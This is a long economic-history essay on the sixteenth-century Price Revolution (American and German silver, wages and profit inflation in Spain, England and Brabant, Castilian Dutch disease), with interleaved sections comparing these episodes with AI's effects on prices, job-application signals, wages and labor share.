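If American silver raised prices, we might expect Spain, which received it first, to have had more inflation than its neighbors. Charotti and colleagues test this with a synthetic control, which compares a country with a weighted mix of others that resembled it before some event. They weighted the mix to match Spanish prices, measured in silver, as closely as possible from 1400 to 1500. It is 41 percent England, 35 percent France and 25 percent Sweden, with a trivial negative weight on Italy. After 1500, and especially after the 1530s, Spanish prices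 rose above those of the mix. Charotti and colleagues estimate that by the middle of the seventeenth century, Spanish prices were up to 200 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. The estimated excess averaged 30 percent from 1500 to 1750, and the gap had closed by 1750.

"Otherwise" here means if Spain had received American silver second, as England, France and Sweden did, not if the mines had never opened. Munro cites four surviving London mint records from between 1561 and 1599, in which Spanish silver made up 75 to 86 percent of the bullion coined. The estimate excludes any inflation that Spain shared with the rest of western Europe, so the full effect of American silver on Spanish prices was presumably larger.

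Charotti and colleagues set each country's prices at 100 in 1500 and plot the gap as the difference between two indexes. The figure of 200 percent is therefore a gap of 200 points, which does not mean that prices were three times as high. Chen and colleagues, who use the same Spanish price series, put prices in 1650 at nearly four times their 1492 level. If the Spanish index stood at about 390 and the gap was 200 points, the comparison index stood at about 190, and Spanish prices were roughly double what they would have been.

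Munro's figures raise a more serious doubt. Between 1511–15 and 1646–50, prices in local money rose 6.8-fold in southern England and 7.4-fold in Brabant, in the southern Low Countries, against 4.6-fold in Spain. Munro attributes most or all of the difference to debasement, since the English silver coinage lost 35.5 percent of its silver over the period and that of the southern Low Countries lost 48.5 percent. But even after correcting for those losses, his figures show slightly less inflation in Spain than in the countries that received its silver. Prices in silver rose 3.5-fold in Spain, about 4.4-fold in England and about 3.8-fold in Brabant.

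The estimates conflict partly because the indexes weight goods differently. The English index is 80 percent food and the Brabant one 74 percent, and food prices rose faster than most others. Hamilton had no household budgets to work from and gave every commodity the same weight. Charotti and colleagues use price series that economists built for estimating national income, which should be easier to compare, and their result holds when they drop any one country or change the starting date. Their estimate is the better evidence on whether prices rose faster in Spain, but how much faster is uncertain. It is much clearer that silver lost most of its purchasing power throughout western Europe.

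### Inflation that began before the silver arrived

The main objection to Bodin and Hamilton is about timing. Prices began a sustained rise in northwestern Europe around 1516–20 and in Spain by 1521–25. Seville received almost no American silver in the 1520s, and large amounts did not arrive until the 1560s. Something else must have started the inflation, and many postwar historians concluded that it was population growth.

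Munro (1999), in *The Monetary Origins of the 'Price Revolution'*, accepts the dates but argues that the first cause was still money, in the form of silver from central Europe. The table gives average output and imports in tons a year. The figures for Europe are minimums because the records of many mines are too patchy to use.

| Decade | Silver from central European mines | American silver reaching Seville |
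|---|---|---|
| 1501–10 | 33 | almost none |
| 1511–20 | 35 | almost none |
| 1521–30 | 42 | almost none |
| 1531–40 | 53 | 9 |
| 1541–50 | 42 | 18 |
| 1561–70 | declining | 94 |

This boom grew out of the bullion famine. When coin was scarce and prices were low, an ounce of silver bought more, so it became profitable to solve two old problems in mining. Central European ore contained silver mixed with copper, and nobody could separate them until smelters learned to draw out the silver with lead. The mines also flooded. Pumps driven by horses or water, and better drainage tunnels, let miners dig much deeper. Both solutions were in use by the 1460s.

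Munro's account has the opposite problem, because it dates the rise in silver output to the 1460s, some fifty years before prices rose. He gives four reasons for the delay. The European economy was recovering, and growing trade absorbed the extra coin. Very large quantities of silver came only after about 1510. Before then, Venetian merchants shipped much of the silver to the eastern Mediterranean to pay for spices and cotton, a trade that the Ottoman conquest of Syria and Egypt disrupted in 1516–17. Finally, credit expanded. From 1507, courts in Antwerp and then in other towns of the Low Countries protected people who bought a merchant's bill from its first owner, so bills could pass from hand to hand almost like money.

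No records of the silver shipments survive, so Munro supports the Venetian argument with figures for copper, which came out of the same ore. Venice's share of central European copper fell from 32 percent in 1491–95 to less than 4 percent twenty years later, while Antwerp's rose from 5 percent to 58 percent. Silver probably moved the same way, but it was far easier to carry and could have followed other routes.

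Antwerp's silver explains northern prices better than Spanish ones. Spain had another source of money, Caribbean gold. By 1550 Seville had received about 58 tons of gold, worth some 640 tons of silver, more than Spain's entire stock of coin in 1492. Hamilton believed this gold had already affected prices in Andalusia and New Castile before 1520. Munro is more cautious, because Europeans set most prices in silver and extra gold would raise them only if it freed silver for use at home. Chen and colleagues estimate that Spain's money stock grew by about 60 percent between 1492 and 1520. That fits an early monetary cause, but the estimate depends partly on their assumption that Spain received a fixed share of the silver mined in central Europe.

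The case that population growth raised prices is weaker. England had about 2.3 million people in the early 1520s, half the lowest common estimate for 1300, yet prices were already rising. In Brabant the number of households fell by 19 percent between 1437 and 1496. The population then grew by about 1 percent a year until 1526, while prices rose by 56 percent.

When more people farm poorer land, grain becomes more expensive relative to cloth, but it doesn't follow that both will cost more silver. More people usually produce more output, and in the equation of exchange, higher output (Y) with the same money supply (M) and velocity (V) means a *lower* price level.

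Population growth could still have raised prices by increasing the velocity of money. The sociologist Jack Goldstone argued that as English towns and markets grew, people specialized more, traded with more partners and passed coins on faster. This is a serious argument for England, where the historian Nicholas Mayhew found that between 1300 and 1700 velocity normally fell when the money stock grew, with the Price Revolution as the one exception. In Spain, however, Chen and colleagues' figures imply that velocity fell by about a quarter between 1492 and 1650, so the Price Revolution does not seem to have been an exception there.

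Malestroit's explanation fails for the early years because the main coinages of western Europe were almost stable when the inflation began. Spain did not change the silver content of its main coin, the *real*, between 1497 and 1686. Debasement mattered a great deal later. Henry VIII of England and his successor cut the silver in the penny by 83 percent between 1526 and 1553, and Elizabeth I restored only part of it.

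The evidence suggests that the inflation was monetary but that American silver did not start it. German silver, gold and credit probably began it, and American silver kept it going, especially from the 1560s, when imports at Seville first exceeded the peak output of the central European mines. This is close to what Hamilton wrote in 1934, although he devoted only a few lines to the early causes.

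### What cheap cognitive work does to prices

Silver was the unit of account, so a fall in its value tended to raise every price, including those of goods made without silver. Automated cognitive labor affects a product's price only to the extent that producers use it to make that product.

Suppose a product costs $100 to make, and $30 of that is cognitive work. If the price of that work falls by 90 percent, the $30 becomes $3 and the total falls by 27 percent, to $73. Another 90 percent fall brings the total to $70.30. As long as the producer uses inputs in fixed proportions, the cost can never fall by more than 30 percent, even if cognitive work becomes free. If cognitive work is only 2 percent of the cost of a service such as a haircut, the first fall would make the haircut 1.8 percent cheaper. The product would then cost about a quarter less relative to a haircut than it did before.

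Prices could double each time the amount of silver per unit of goods doubled, so there was no ceiling on how far they could rise.

Fixed proportions are the cautious assumption. In practice a firm will use more of an input that has become cheaper and less of some others, for instance by running more simulations and building fewer prototypes. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily it can do this. If the elasticity is one, spending on cognitive work stays at 30 percent of the total, and the cost of the product is proportional to the price of that work raised to the power 0.3. A 90 percent fall in that price then cuts the cost of the product by about half, since 0.1^0.3 is about 0.5. For most industries, nobody knows whether fixed proportions or an elasticity of one is closer to the truth. Prices may also fall less than costs, because a seller with few competitors can keep part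 of the saving as profit.

In the equation of exchange, AI affects output (Y). If it allowed a country to produce 10 percent more with the same money stock and velocity, the price level would fall by about 9 percent. In early modern Spain, growing output likewise kept prices well below the level that silver alone would have produced.

A modern central bank would not let the price level fall like this if it could help it. Most aim for inflation of about 2 percent a year. If AI pushed inflation down to 1 percent, the bank would lower interest rates to encourage borrowing and spending until prices again rose by 2 percent on average. Suppose a quarter of household spending goes on things that AI makes 4 percent cheaper every year. For the average to be 2 percent, the prices of everything else must rise by 4 percent:

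0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × 4 = 2

After ten years the price level would be 22 percent higher, just as it would have been without AI. But the money prices of things in the first group would have fallen by a third, while those of everything else would have risen by nearly 50 percent. People might well complain about inflation in rents and haircuts even though AI had made the country richer.

The bank could miss its target in either direction. It can't cut interest rates far below zero, so a very rapid fall in costs might bring some years of deflation. A boom in data centers could instead push inflation above the target, and AI's demand for memory is already raising phone prices. Still, persistent inflation or deflation would be a failure of monetary policy. Philip II had no such policy for silver. His government carefully limited the supply of small copper-based coins, but the amount of silver depended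 on what miners found and what foreigners would sell.

### Cover letters and other signals

One kind of cognitive work does lose its value when it becomes abundant. Employers value a cover letter mainly for what it reveals about the person who wrote it. The economist Michael Spence set out the theory of such signals in 1973. A signal works if sending it takes able people less effort than others, so that they find it worth sending and the others mostly do not. If everyone can send it without effort, employers learn nothing from it.

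Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, a website where freelancers apply for short jobs with a written proposal and a price. The proposals matter because employers have little time. About 60 applications arrive within minutes, as Galdin explains in the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* Galdin and Silbert used a language model to rate how closely each proposal for a coding job addressed that job. They used click records to see how long each applicant had spent on their proposal.

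Before language models came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another improved the applicant's chances as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and the applicants who did more of it were more likely to finish the job successfully. After the models spread, employers would pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

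Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the old market and removed the proposals from it. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Average wages fell by 5 percent. One reason is that able workers tended to ask for more money, and without a way to show their ability they lost out to cheaper competitors. Employers were about as well off as before, since lower wages made up for weaker workers.

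Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (latest version November 2026), examined 5.8 million applications to see what changed after the same website introduced the AI tool in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored letter and a callback fell by 52 percent. It fell for letters written with or without the tool, because employers could not tell which was which. Debased coins cause the same trouble, since people who can't tell bad coins from good ones become wary of both.

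The comparison with coins is limited because an applicant can't make up for a worthless letter by sending three. Someone whose silver had lost 70 percent of its value could still buy the same bread with a little over three times as much silver.

Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, completed jobs or wages, which does not fit the 5 percent fall in Galdin and Silbert's simulation. The results do not directly contradict each other, because the simulation removed the signal completely, while on the real website it only weakened, and Cui and colleagues' data end in September 2023. Employers also adapted. The correlation between callbacks and an applicant's reputation score, which reflects past work on the site, rose by 22 percent. This may not have helped employers much, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3 percent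 of the variation in ability. It probably hurts newcomers, who have no past work to show.

Other studies suggest that the damage is real but partial. In experiments by Bo Cowgill and colleagues, described by Columbia Business School, generative AI made evaluators 4 to 9 percent worse at distinguishing skilled candidates from less qualified ones. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved weaker applicants' letters the most, but mainly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight, so the applicants got no more interviews. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

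The evidence comes mostly from hiring. College essays should have the same problem, because admissions officers also use them to judge applicants and can't see who wrote them. A merchant who doubted a coin could have it assayed, but Cui and colleagues note that tools for detecting AI-written text are still unreliable, so a person who writes a good letter unaided can't easily prove it.

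## Wages in Spain, England and the southern Netherlands

From 1501 to 1535, a master mason in southern England earned sixpence a day. The price of the food, fuel and cloth he bought rose by almost half over those years, so his wage bought much less by the end. Since the 1920s, economic historians have argued over how many European workers lost income in this way, and whether their employers' gains financed the beginnings of modern industry.

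### Hamilton's profit inflation

Earl Hamilton made the case in 1929. Prices rose during the sixteenth century, wages lagged behind, and employers kept the difference, which economists call profit inflation. In Hamilton's view it gave merchants and manufacturers both the money to invest and a strong reason to invest it. He illustrated the argument with an imaginary English or French producer:

| | Start of the century | End of the century |
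|---|---|---|
| Sales | £100,000 | £250,000 |
| Wages | £60,000 | £75,000 |
| Rent | £20,000 | £50,000 |
| Profit | £20,000 | £125,000 |

Hamilton wrote that the lag of wages behind prices had quadrupled profits, from 25 percent of costs to 100 percent. This result depends on his assumption that prices rose 2.5-fold while the wage bill grew by only a quarter.

John Maynard Keynes adopted the idea a year later in *A Treatise on Money*. He argued that nations grow rich when prices run ahead of costs, and he dated England's profit inflation to 1550–1650 and Spain's to 1520–1590. He thought Hamilton's wage figures might be convincing for Spain but must exaggerate the lag in England and France. Later research on England and Spain has almost reversed that judgment.

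### What a day's pay bought

Munro's *Money, Prices, Wages, and ‘Profit Inflation’ in Spain, the Southern Netherlands* (2008) tested the thesis with better records for southern England and for Brabant, the region around Antwerp and Brussels. It left out France because the French price and wage data were too unreliable. The table shows real wages as an index (1501–10 average = 100). The English and Brabant figures are for master masons and carpenters, and the Spanish ones come from Hamilton's general wage index.

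| Years | Spain | Southern England | Brabant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1526–30 | 92 | 67 | 85 |
| 1556–60 | 97 | 53 | 85 |
| 1561–65 | 91 | 61 | 133 |
| 1596–1600 | 87 | 39 | 87 |
| 1611–15 | 116 | 40 | 111 |
| 1631–35 | 101 | 39 | 78 |
| 1646–50 | 90 | 41 | 70 |

By the 1640s an English builder's daily wage bought about two fifths of what it had bought at the start of the sixteenth century. Spanish wages never fell more than about 13 percent below their starting level, even though Spain received the silver first. Brabant's builders did well for most of the period. A master who worked 210 days a year could buy 8.8 standard baskets of household goods in 1501–05 and 12.3 in 1561–65, but only 6.4 in 1646–50.

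The fall in English real wages is probably somewhat exaggerated. The price basket contains grain instead of bread and beer, whose prices probably rose less because they included the cost of bakers' and brewers' labor. Daily rates also don't measure how many days people worked. Most English adults did not live on money wages. Many grew food themselves, and those who sold it gained from high prices.

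### Did employers gain?

Munro's main criticism is that Hamilton should have compared wages with the prices of industrial goods. A clothmaker gains only if the price of cloth rises faster than his weavers' pay, so a rise in the price of bread does not help him.

In England, wages fell behind industrial prices, but by much less than they fell behind the cost of living. With 1501–10 as 100, the ratio of builders' wages to industrial prices dropped to 69 in 1616–20 and recovered to 85 by 1646–50. On a broader index of industrial prices, the low point was 62, in the late 1620s. In Brabant the ratio stayed above 117 from the early 1530s onward and reached 186 in 1561–65, the opposite of profit inflation. Hamilton never compiled an index of industrial prices for Spain, but Spanish wages roughly kept up with prices in general. From the 1560s grain often rose faster than the average, so industrial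 prices must have risen more slowly than the average, which left little room for extra profit.

Munro's English figures can be applied to Hamilton's example. By 1596–1600 industrial prices had risen 2.71-fold and builders' wages had doubled. The producer would have sold goods for £271,000, paid £120,000 in wages and £54,000 in rent, and kept £97,000. Profit would have been 36 percent of sales, up from 20 percent but well short of Hamilton's 50 percent. Even this overstates profit, because the example leaves out raw materials and fuel. The historian John Nef objected in 1936 that timber and charcoal had become much more expensive and had squeezed many English manufacturers.

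The same exercise gives an impossible answer for Brabant. In 1561–65, near the height of Antwerp's prosperity, wages alone would have come to £210,000 on sales of £187,000. Manufacturers can't have operated at such a loss, so either their workers produced more per day than assumed or builders' wages are a poor guide to what they paid. Munro used builders' wages because few other wage records cover the whole period and many textile workers were paid by the piece. He reasoned that employers had to compete for the same people, but the Brabant result suggests that builders' and textile workers' wages were only loosely related.

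The economist David Felix found in 1956 that countries with more profit inflation did not have faster industrial growth. Munro thinks that Brabant's industry probably grew more than England's until the 1570s, despite its expensive labor. Brabant prospered with a wage history similar to Spain's, although Hamilton had blamed Spain's failure to industrialize partly on wages that kept up with prices.

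The logic also has a gap, because if labor was becoming cheaper, employers had less reason to spend their profits on machinery when they could hire more people. Munro suggests that inflation helped industry mainly by making loans cheaper, because borrowers repaid fixed sums in money that had lost some of its value. This effect was probably small, since English prices rose by an average of only about 1.3 percent a year between the start of the sixteenth century and the late 1640s. Interest rates themselves fell by much more, going from 20 percent to 10 percent at Antwerp between 1511 and 1550.

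Profit inflation may have given some English employers a moderate advantage. It does not explain the rise of capitalism.

### Why wages took different paths

English wages moved in steps, with long pauses between them. A master mason's rate stayed at 12 pence a day from 1581 to 1625, while prices rose by more than half. Custom probably held many rates in place. Keynes later remarked that trade unions resist every cut in money wages but don't strike over every rise in the cost of living. The same reluctance to strike over rising prices may explain why employers could let inflation reduce real wages.

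Brabant's builders won raises much more often. Their daily pay rose from about 12 *groot*, the local penny, in 1501–05 to about 53 in 1576–80. The Belgian historian Herman Van der Wee attributed this to stronger guilds and a more advanced economy. This is plausible, but wealth alone did not guarantee good pay. Munro points out that an Antwerp builder could buy 10.8 baskets a year at the start of the fifteenth century, when the town was a commercial backwater, and only 7.8 in the early 1530s, when it was a center of European trade.

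The guilds did not protect their members forever. Their wage rate stayed at 72 groot from about 1600 until 1668. By the late 1640s prices had risen by two thirds, and the index of real wages had fallen from 115 to 70. War reduced real wages faster. During the Dutch revolt against Spain, grain prices in Brabant nearly doubled between 1576–80 and 1586–90, and real wages fell by about a third.

Population matters most for England. As more people needed food and work, food prices rose faster than both wages and cloth prices. English grain prices rose almost ninefold between 1501–10 and 1646–50, while the prices of industrial goods rose a little over threefold. But Munro doubts that population growth can explain everything, because real wages fell most steeply when England's population was still only about half its medieval peak.

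Henry VIII and his successor caused some of that early fall by reducing the silver in English coins. Between 1541–45 and 1551–55, while they were doing so, prices rose by 56 percent and masons' wages by only 22 percent. Brabant's rulers removed more silver from their coins over the whole period than England's did, but for most of the sixteenth century builders there obtained raises that made up for the debasement.

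Spain kept its silver coins stable, so workers there had less inflation to catch up with. They also seem to have gained from a devastating epidemic at the end of the sixteenth century, which Hamilton noted, as Munro mentions in his review of Hamilton's book. Spanish money wages then rose by 26 percent between 1596–1600 and 1601–05, while prices rose by 10 percent, as we would expect if the epidemic had made workers scarce.

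### How much of the loss was due to silver

American silver arrived too late to be the main cause of the fall in English real wages. By 1556–60 wages had lost 47 of the 59 points they would lose by the late 1640s, and large shipments did not start reaching Seville until the 1560s. Central European silver and expanding credit could have contributed earlier, since they probably started the inflation.

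Relative prices provide another check on how much of the wage loss money could explain. A larger money stock should eventually raise prices and wages together. Some may rise faster than others, for instance because farmers can't quickly grow more wheat, but grain should not become permanently more expensive relative to cloth. By 1646–50 English builders' wages had fallen by 15 percent relative to industrial goods and by 68 percent relative to grain. The loss that money could explain is therefore probably closer to 15 percent than to the full 59 percent, though it may have peaked at about 30 percent around 1620. These estimates are rough because changes in how much people produced per day would also affect the ratios.

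Silver hurt workers mainly when their pay was slow to adjust. Spanish workers lost little because their pay adjusted fairly quickly. English real wages began to recover because inflation ended in the 1650s while money wages kept rising slowly. By 1671–75, the English real-wage index was back above 51.

### When the cheap input does the work

New World silver hurt a mason by reducing what his wages could buy. A large enough raise would have made up for the loss, because his employer still needed someone to lay the stones. AI, by contrast, can do a worker's task, so a raise may make things worse. A translator who asks for a higher fee gives the client another reason to use a machine.

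That doesn't mean AI must lower wages. It also raises output, which can increase the demand for whatever people still do. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, uses a model in which either effect can win. Output is

Y = K^α × [H^ρ + A^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

K is physical capital such as buildings and machines, H is human labor, and A is effective AI labor, the amount of AI multiplied by its productivity. The exponent α measures the importance of physical capital, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between people and AI. If firms pay workers what an extra hour adds to output, the wage is

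w = (1−α) × K^α × [H^ρ + A^ρ]^((1−α−ρ)/ρ) × H^(ρ−1),

and the labor share, the part of income paid to workers, is

wH/Y = (1−α) × H^ρ / (H^ρ + A^ρ).

Yango also includes a constant markup of prices over costs, which lowers the level of wages but does not affect the percentage changes below.

When σ is above 1, more AI makes the bracket in the wage equation larger. This raises the wage if 1−α−ρ is positive, which is the case when σ is below 1/α. With α at one third, as is common in such models, the turning point is an elasticity of 3. When σ is below 1, more AI makes the bracket smaller, but its exponent is then negative, so the wage still rises. The turning point for the labor share is an elasticity of 1. Above that, more AI lowers the share because A^ρ grows.

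Suppose human labor and physical capital stay at 1 while AI labor grows from 1 to 4. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is one half and the bracket rises from 1 + 1 = 2 to 1 + 2 = 3. Its exponent is one third, so the wage is multiplied by 1.5^(1/3), or about 1.14. The labor share falls from (2/3)/2, or 33 percent, to (2/3)/3, or 22 percent. The table also gives results for a lower and a higher elasticity.

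| Elasticity between people and AI | Output | Wage | Labor share, starting at 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +37% | +119% | 53% |
| 2 | +72% | +14% | 22% |
| 5 | +79% | −11% | 17% |

Output grows most in the case where wages fall. In that case, AI does nearly the same work as people, so the economy gets much more of that work, but each person is easier to replace.

The fall in the wage depends on physical capital staying fixed. More AI makes buildings and machines more valuable, which should encourage firms to invest. If they invested until capital earned its old return, then with an elasticity of 5 the capital stock would grow 2.4-fold and the wage would end up 19 percent higher. The labor share would still be only 17 percent. How long wages stayed lower would therefore depend partly on how quickly firms could build.

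Yango sets the elasticity at 2 and considers values above 3 implausible. The estimates behind that judgment mostly lie between 0.4 and 1.3, but they measure how easily businesses substitute capital in general for labor. A factory with more machines usually still needs operators, whereas a company with a model that writes advertising copy may not need a copywriter, so the elasticity for particular jobs could be far higher. There are few direct estimates for AI.

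### Winners and losers behind the average

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, assume that AI is a perfect substitute for some workers, such as routine coders and translators, but not for people who help build AI or for others such as nurses and managers. In their model, the pay of replaceable workers falls in absolute terms during the transition. The pay of nurses and managers grows in line with the economy, and that of AI builders grows faster.

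The replaceable workers' wage falls because it cannot exceed the price of AI that does the same work. Competition among AI companies pushes that price down to the cost of producing it, which includes the builders' wages. While both people and AI are doing the replaceable work, these conditions fix the pay gap:

builders' wage / replaceable workers' wage = (c × AI productivity)^(1/b),

where b is the builders' share of the cost of producing AI and c is a constant. If that share is one half, doubling AI productivity makes the gap four times as wide. The number of people in each group does not enter the equation. Retraining some coders as AI engineers would help those who switched, but in this model it would not narrow the gap for the rest.

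A rising average wage can hide a falling labor share. Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the two can occur together because the average wage is the labor share multiplied by output per hour. If the share falls from 60 to 57 percent while output per hour rises by 10 percent, the average wage rises by 4.5 percent. They estimate that the declining labor share contributed about 16 percent of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019.

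The principle is sound, but the estimate is fragile. Their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour of labor, so measuring labor in minutes instead of hours would change the estimated effect even if the economy stayed the same. They also assume competitive markets, and they expect wages to fall with the labor share if it falls because large companies have gained market power.

### The cost of replacing a worker

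In the long run, AI may be able to do nearly every task. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, examines an economy with artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. As computing power grows, the economy automates all bottleneck work, the tasks essential to further growth. Pay then moves toward the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, since employers wouldn't pay much more than that when they could use computers instead.

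Suppose 100 units of computing power could do the work of a country's entire workforce, and each unit adds $10 billion a year to output. With 100 units installed, people and computers each produce $1 trillion, and workers receive half of all income. With 9,900 units, output is $100 trillion, and workers still earn $1 trillion, now only 1 percent of income. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that in Restrepo's model total wages do not end up lower than they were before such AI existed. Individual workers could still earn less, and nearly all the growth would go to the owners of computing power.

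The limit on pay could fall more slowly than the price of AI services. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for every job, each unit of computing power would produce twice as much and be worth twice as much, so the computing power needed to replace a given worker would have the same value as before. The limit falls for jobs in which AI improves faster than average and rises for the others.

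Physical work may be in the second group. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops Restrepo's assumption that all tasks are equally hard to automate. Walking through a cluttered room or handling soft objects is easy for people but can take enormous computing power. If such tasks are essential and need more computing power than the world can spare, people will continue to do them and the labor share can stay above zero for a long time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes a similar argument about checking AI's work. If people can verify only a limited amount, producing more AI output doesn't increase the amount they can trust.

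Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, reach a more gradual forecast by studying how automation has worked so far. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Over fifty years, that gap more than quadruples machines' productivity relative to people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. According to a summary of their talk in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), automation accounts for around half of past economic growth. The March 2026 version of the paper, the latest found, carries a warning that its numbers may change.

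Weak links limit the gains. Jones and Tonetti use this term for tasks that the economy still needs however well it does the others. Suppose cognitive work earns 30 percent of income and the elasticity of substitution between it and everything else is one half. If cognitive work became unlimited and free, output would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 43 percent. If software alone became free and it earned 2 percent of income, output would rise by about 2 percent. People who do the remaining tasks could earn more, as in the first row of the earlier table.

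Jones (2026) differs from Restrepo mainly on timing. Restrepo describes where the economy ends up once computing power is abundant enough. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that growth won't accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. Workers would have longer to adjust, and their pay could rise during that time, but the tasks that protect them are also the ones companies have the strongest incentive to automate next.

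### Jobs and pay so far

The clearest sign of replacement has been among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from the largest payroll company in the United States to compare jobs that AI can do much of, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed jobs. The August 2025 version found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed ones since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or growing.

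The comparison allows for anything that affected a whole company at once, so if a firm cut all its hiring because business was bad, that would not count as an effect of AI. The decline was also concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks instead of to assist with them, which is hard to explain by a general slowdown in hiring. But companies did not adopt AI at random, and firms had hired many young programmers during the pandemic, when borrowing was cheap. Some of the decline in exposed jobs could be a correction that would have happened anyway. The study makes it likely that AI reduced entry-level hiring, but does not show that it caused the full 13 percent decline.

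English builders kept their work but lost purchasing power, whereas young Americans in exposed occupations seem to have kept their pay rates but found fewer jobs. Models in which wages adjust freely, such as Jackson and Kanik's, don't account for employers who can't easily cut salaries but can leave vacancies unfilled.

Evidence from Denmark suggests the opposite. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official employment records. They compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average, but the study found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent.

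Both results can be right. The Danish study mainly measures people who already had jobs, while the American decline is among people trying to start a career. Denmark's labor institutions also differ from those in the United States. Neither set of data reaches 2026, so both reflect the effects of weaker AI systems than employers can buy now.

In December 2026 the International Business Times reported, in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, that employees' pay and benefits had made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter.

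By a broader measure that Autor and Kausik cite, the US labor share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. Economists have attributed the decline to older forms of automation, foreign competition, weaker unions, an aging population and the growing power of large companies. The 2026 figure therefore mostly continues an old trend, and it can't show by itself whether AI has accelerated it. A larger fall in the industries and firms that use AI most, after allowing for their earlier trends, would be evidence that it has.

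Total pay can rise while labor's share of national income falls. If national income grows by 4 percent and labor's share falls from 50 to 49.6 percent, total pay rises by about 3 percent. AI could also lower the share without replacing any workers. When a data center operator pays high prices for scarce memory chips, the chip maker's profit rises faster than its wage bill, and labor's share falls even if none of the data center's customers has cut a job.

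## Castile's export industries: a boom followed by decline

Spanish wages roughly kept up with Spanish prices, which protected workers but hurt employers who sold abroad. Castilian clothmakers had to pay more for labor as the silver arrived, but could not charge foreign customers much more than clothmakers elsewhere did. Manufacturers were also losing customers at home to imports. In 1586 the Cortes, Castile's representative assembly, asked Philip II to stop foreigners from exchanging candles, glass trinkets, jewelry and cutlery for Spanish gold.

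Economists call this problem Dutch disease, because manufacturing in the Netherlands suffered after the price of Dutch natural gas rose in the 1970s. It begins when a country spends a windfall at home. Some of the money goes on traded goods, which compete with foreign products. Their prices hardly change, because merchants can import more. The rest goes on non-traded goods and services, such as fresh meat and building work, which local workers have to supply. The prices of these rise, and so do those workers' wages. Exporters have to match the higher wages, although the world price of what they sell has not changed. Their profits shrink, and workers and capital leave for other industries.

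This shift can happen without anyone making a mistake. A country that has become richer can import more cloth but not haircuts, so some of its weavers become barbers. Drelichman and Voth (2008) point out in *Institutions and the Resource Curse in Early Modern Spain* that the shift should reverse when the windfall ends. Dutch disease alone therefore can't explain a decline that lasted for centuries.

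### A model of the windfall

The economic historian Mauricio Drelichman turned the argument into a model and tested it on Spanish prices in *The Curse of Moctezuma* (2003), an early version of an article that appeared in 2005. In the model people produce traded goods, produce non-traded goods or serve in the army. The output of traded goods is

Y_T = Z_T × N_T^α × K_T^(1−α),

where N_T is the number of workers, K_T is capital, Z_T is productivity and α is a number between 0 and 1. Each extra worker adds less than the one before. Non-traded goods have an equation of the same form. Wages must be equal in the two sectors, since otherwise workers would move. Households spend a fixed share γ of their budget on traded goods, so

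p = ((1 − γ) / γ) × (C_T / C_N),

where p is the price of non-traded goods relative to traded ones, and C_T and C_N are the amounts of each that people consume.

Silver enters the model only as extra income. Households can exchange it for foreign goods, which raises their consumption of traded goods, C_T, at once. They can consume more non-traded goods only if some workers leave the traded sector to produce them, and the price of non-traded goods, p, has to rise to attract those workers.

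A simple case gives an idea of the sizes involved. Suppose there is no army, households spend half their income on each kind of good, α is one half in both sectors, and the sectors start out equal. The model then gives these results:

| Yearly windfall, as a share of initial national income | None | 6% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers making traded goods | 50% | 47% | 44% |
| Relative price of non-traded goods | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
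| Output of traded goods | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| Consumption of traded goods | 100 | 109 | 118 |

People are better off with the windfall even though they make fewer traded goods, so the economist Sweder van Wijnbergen objected that "disease" was hardly the right word.

In Drelichman's model, the harm comes from a wrong forecast. Households decide how much to spend by adding up all the silver they expect to receive, giving less weight to later years. If they know the silver will last only thirty years, they save part of it and live partly on the interest afterward. If they think it will last forever, they spend all of it each year and are no richer than before when it stops. If they expect it to grow, they borrow against future silver and end up poorer than they were before any arrived.

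The model therefore predicts that relative prices will change when people learn something new about their wealth, which may be well before or after the silver arrives. The price of non-traded goods should jump on news of a rich mine and drop when people realize they were too optimistic.

### Relative prices from 1531 to 1600

To test this, Drelichman needed separate price indexes for traded and non-traded goods. He took the prices from Hamilton, who had collected them for 158 goods in four regions. He counted a good as traded, as with wheat but not fresh meat, if he found evidence that merchants imported or exported it. Hamilton had weighted all goods equally, but Drelichman took his weights from old account books, mainly those of Queen Joanna's household at Tordesillas in 1546, which contain 3,583 entries for 215 goods.

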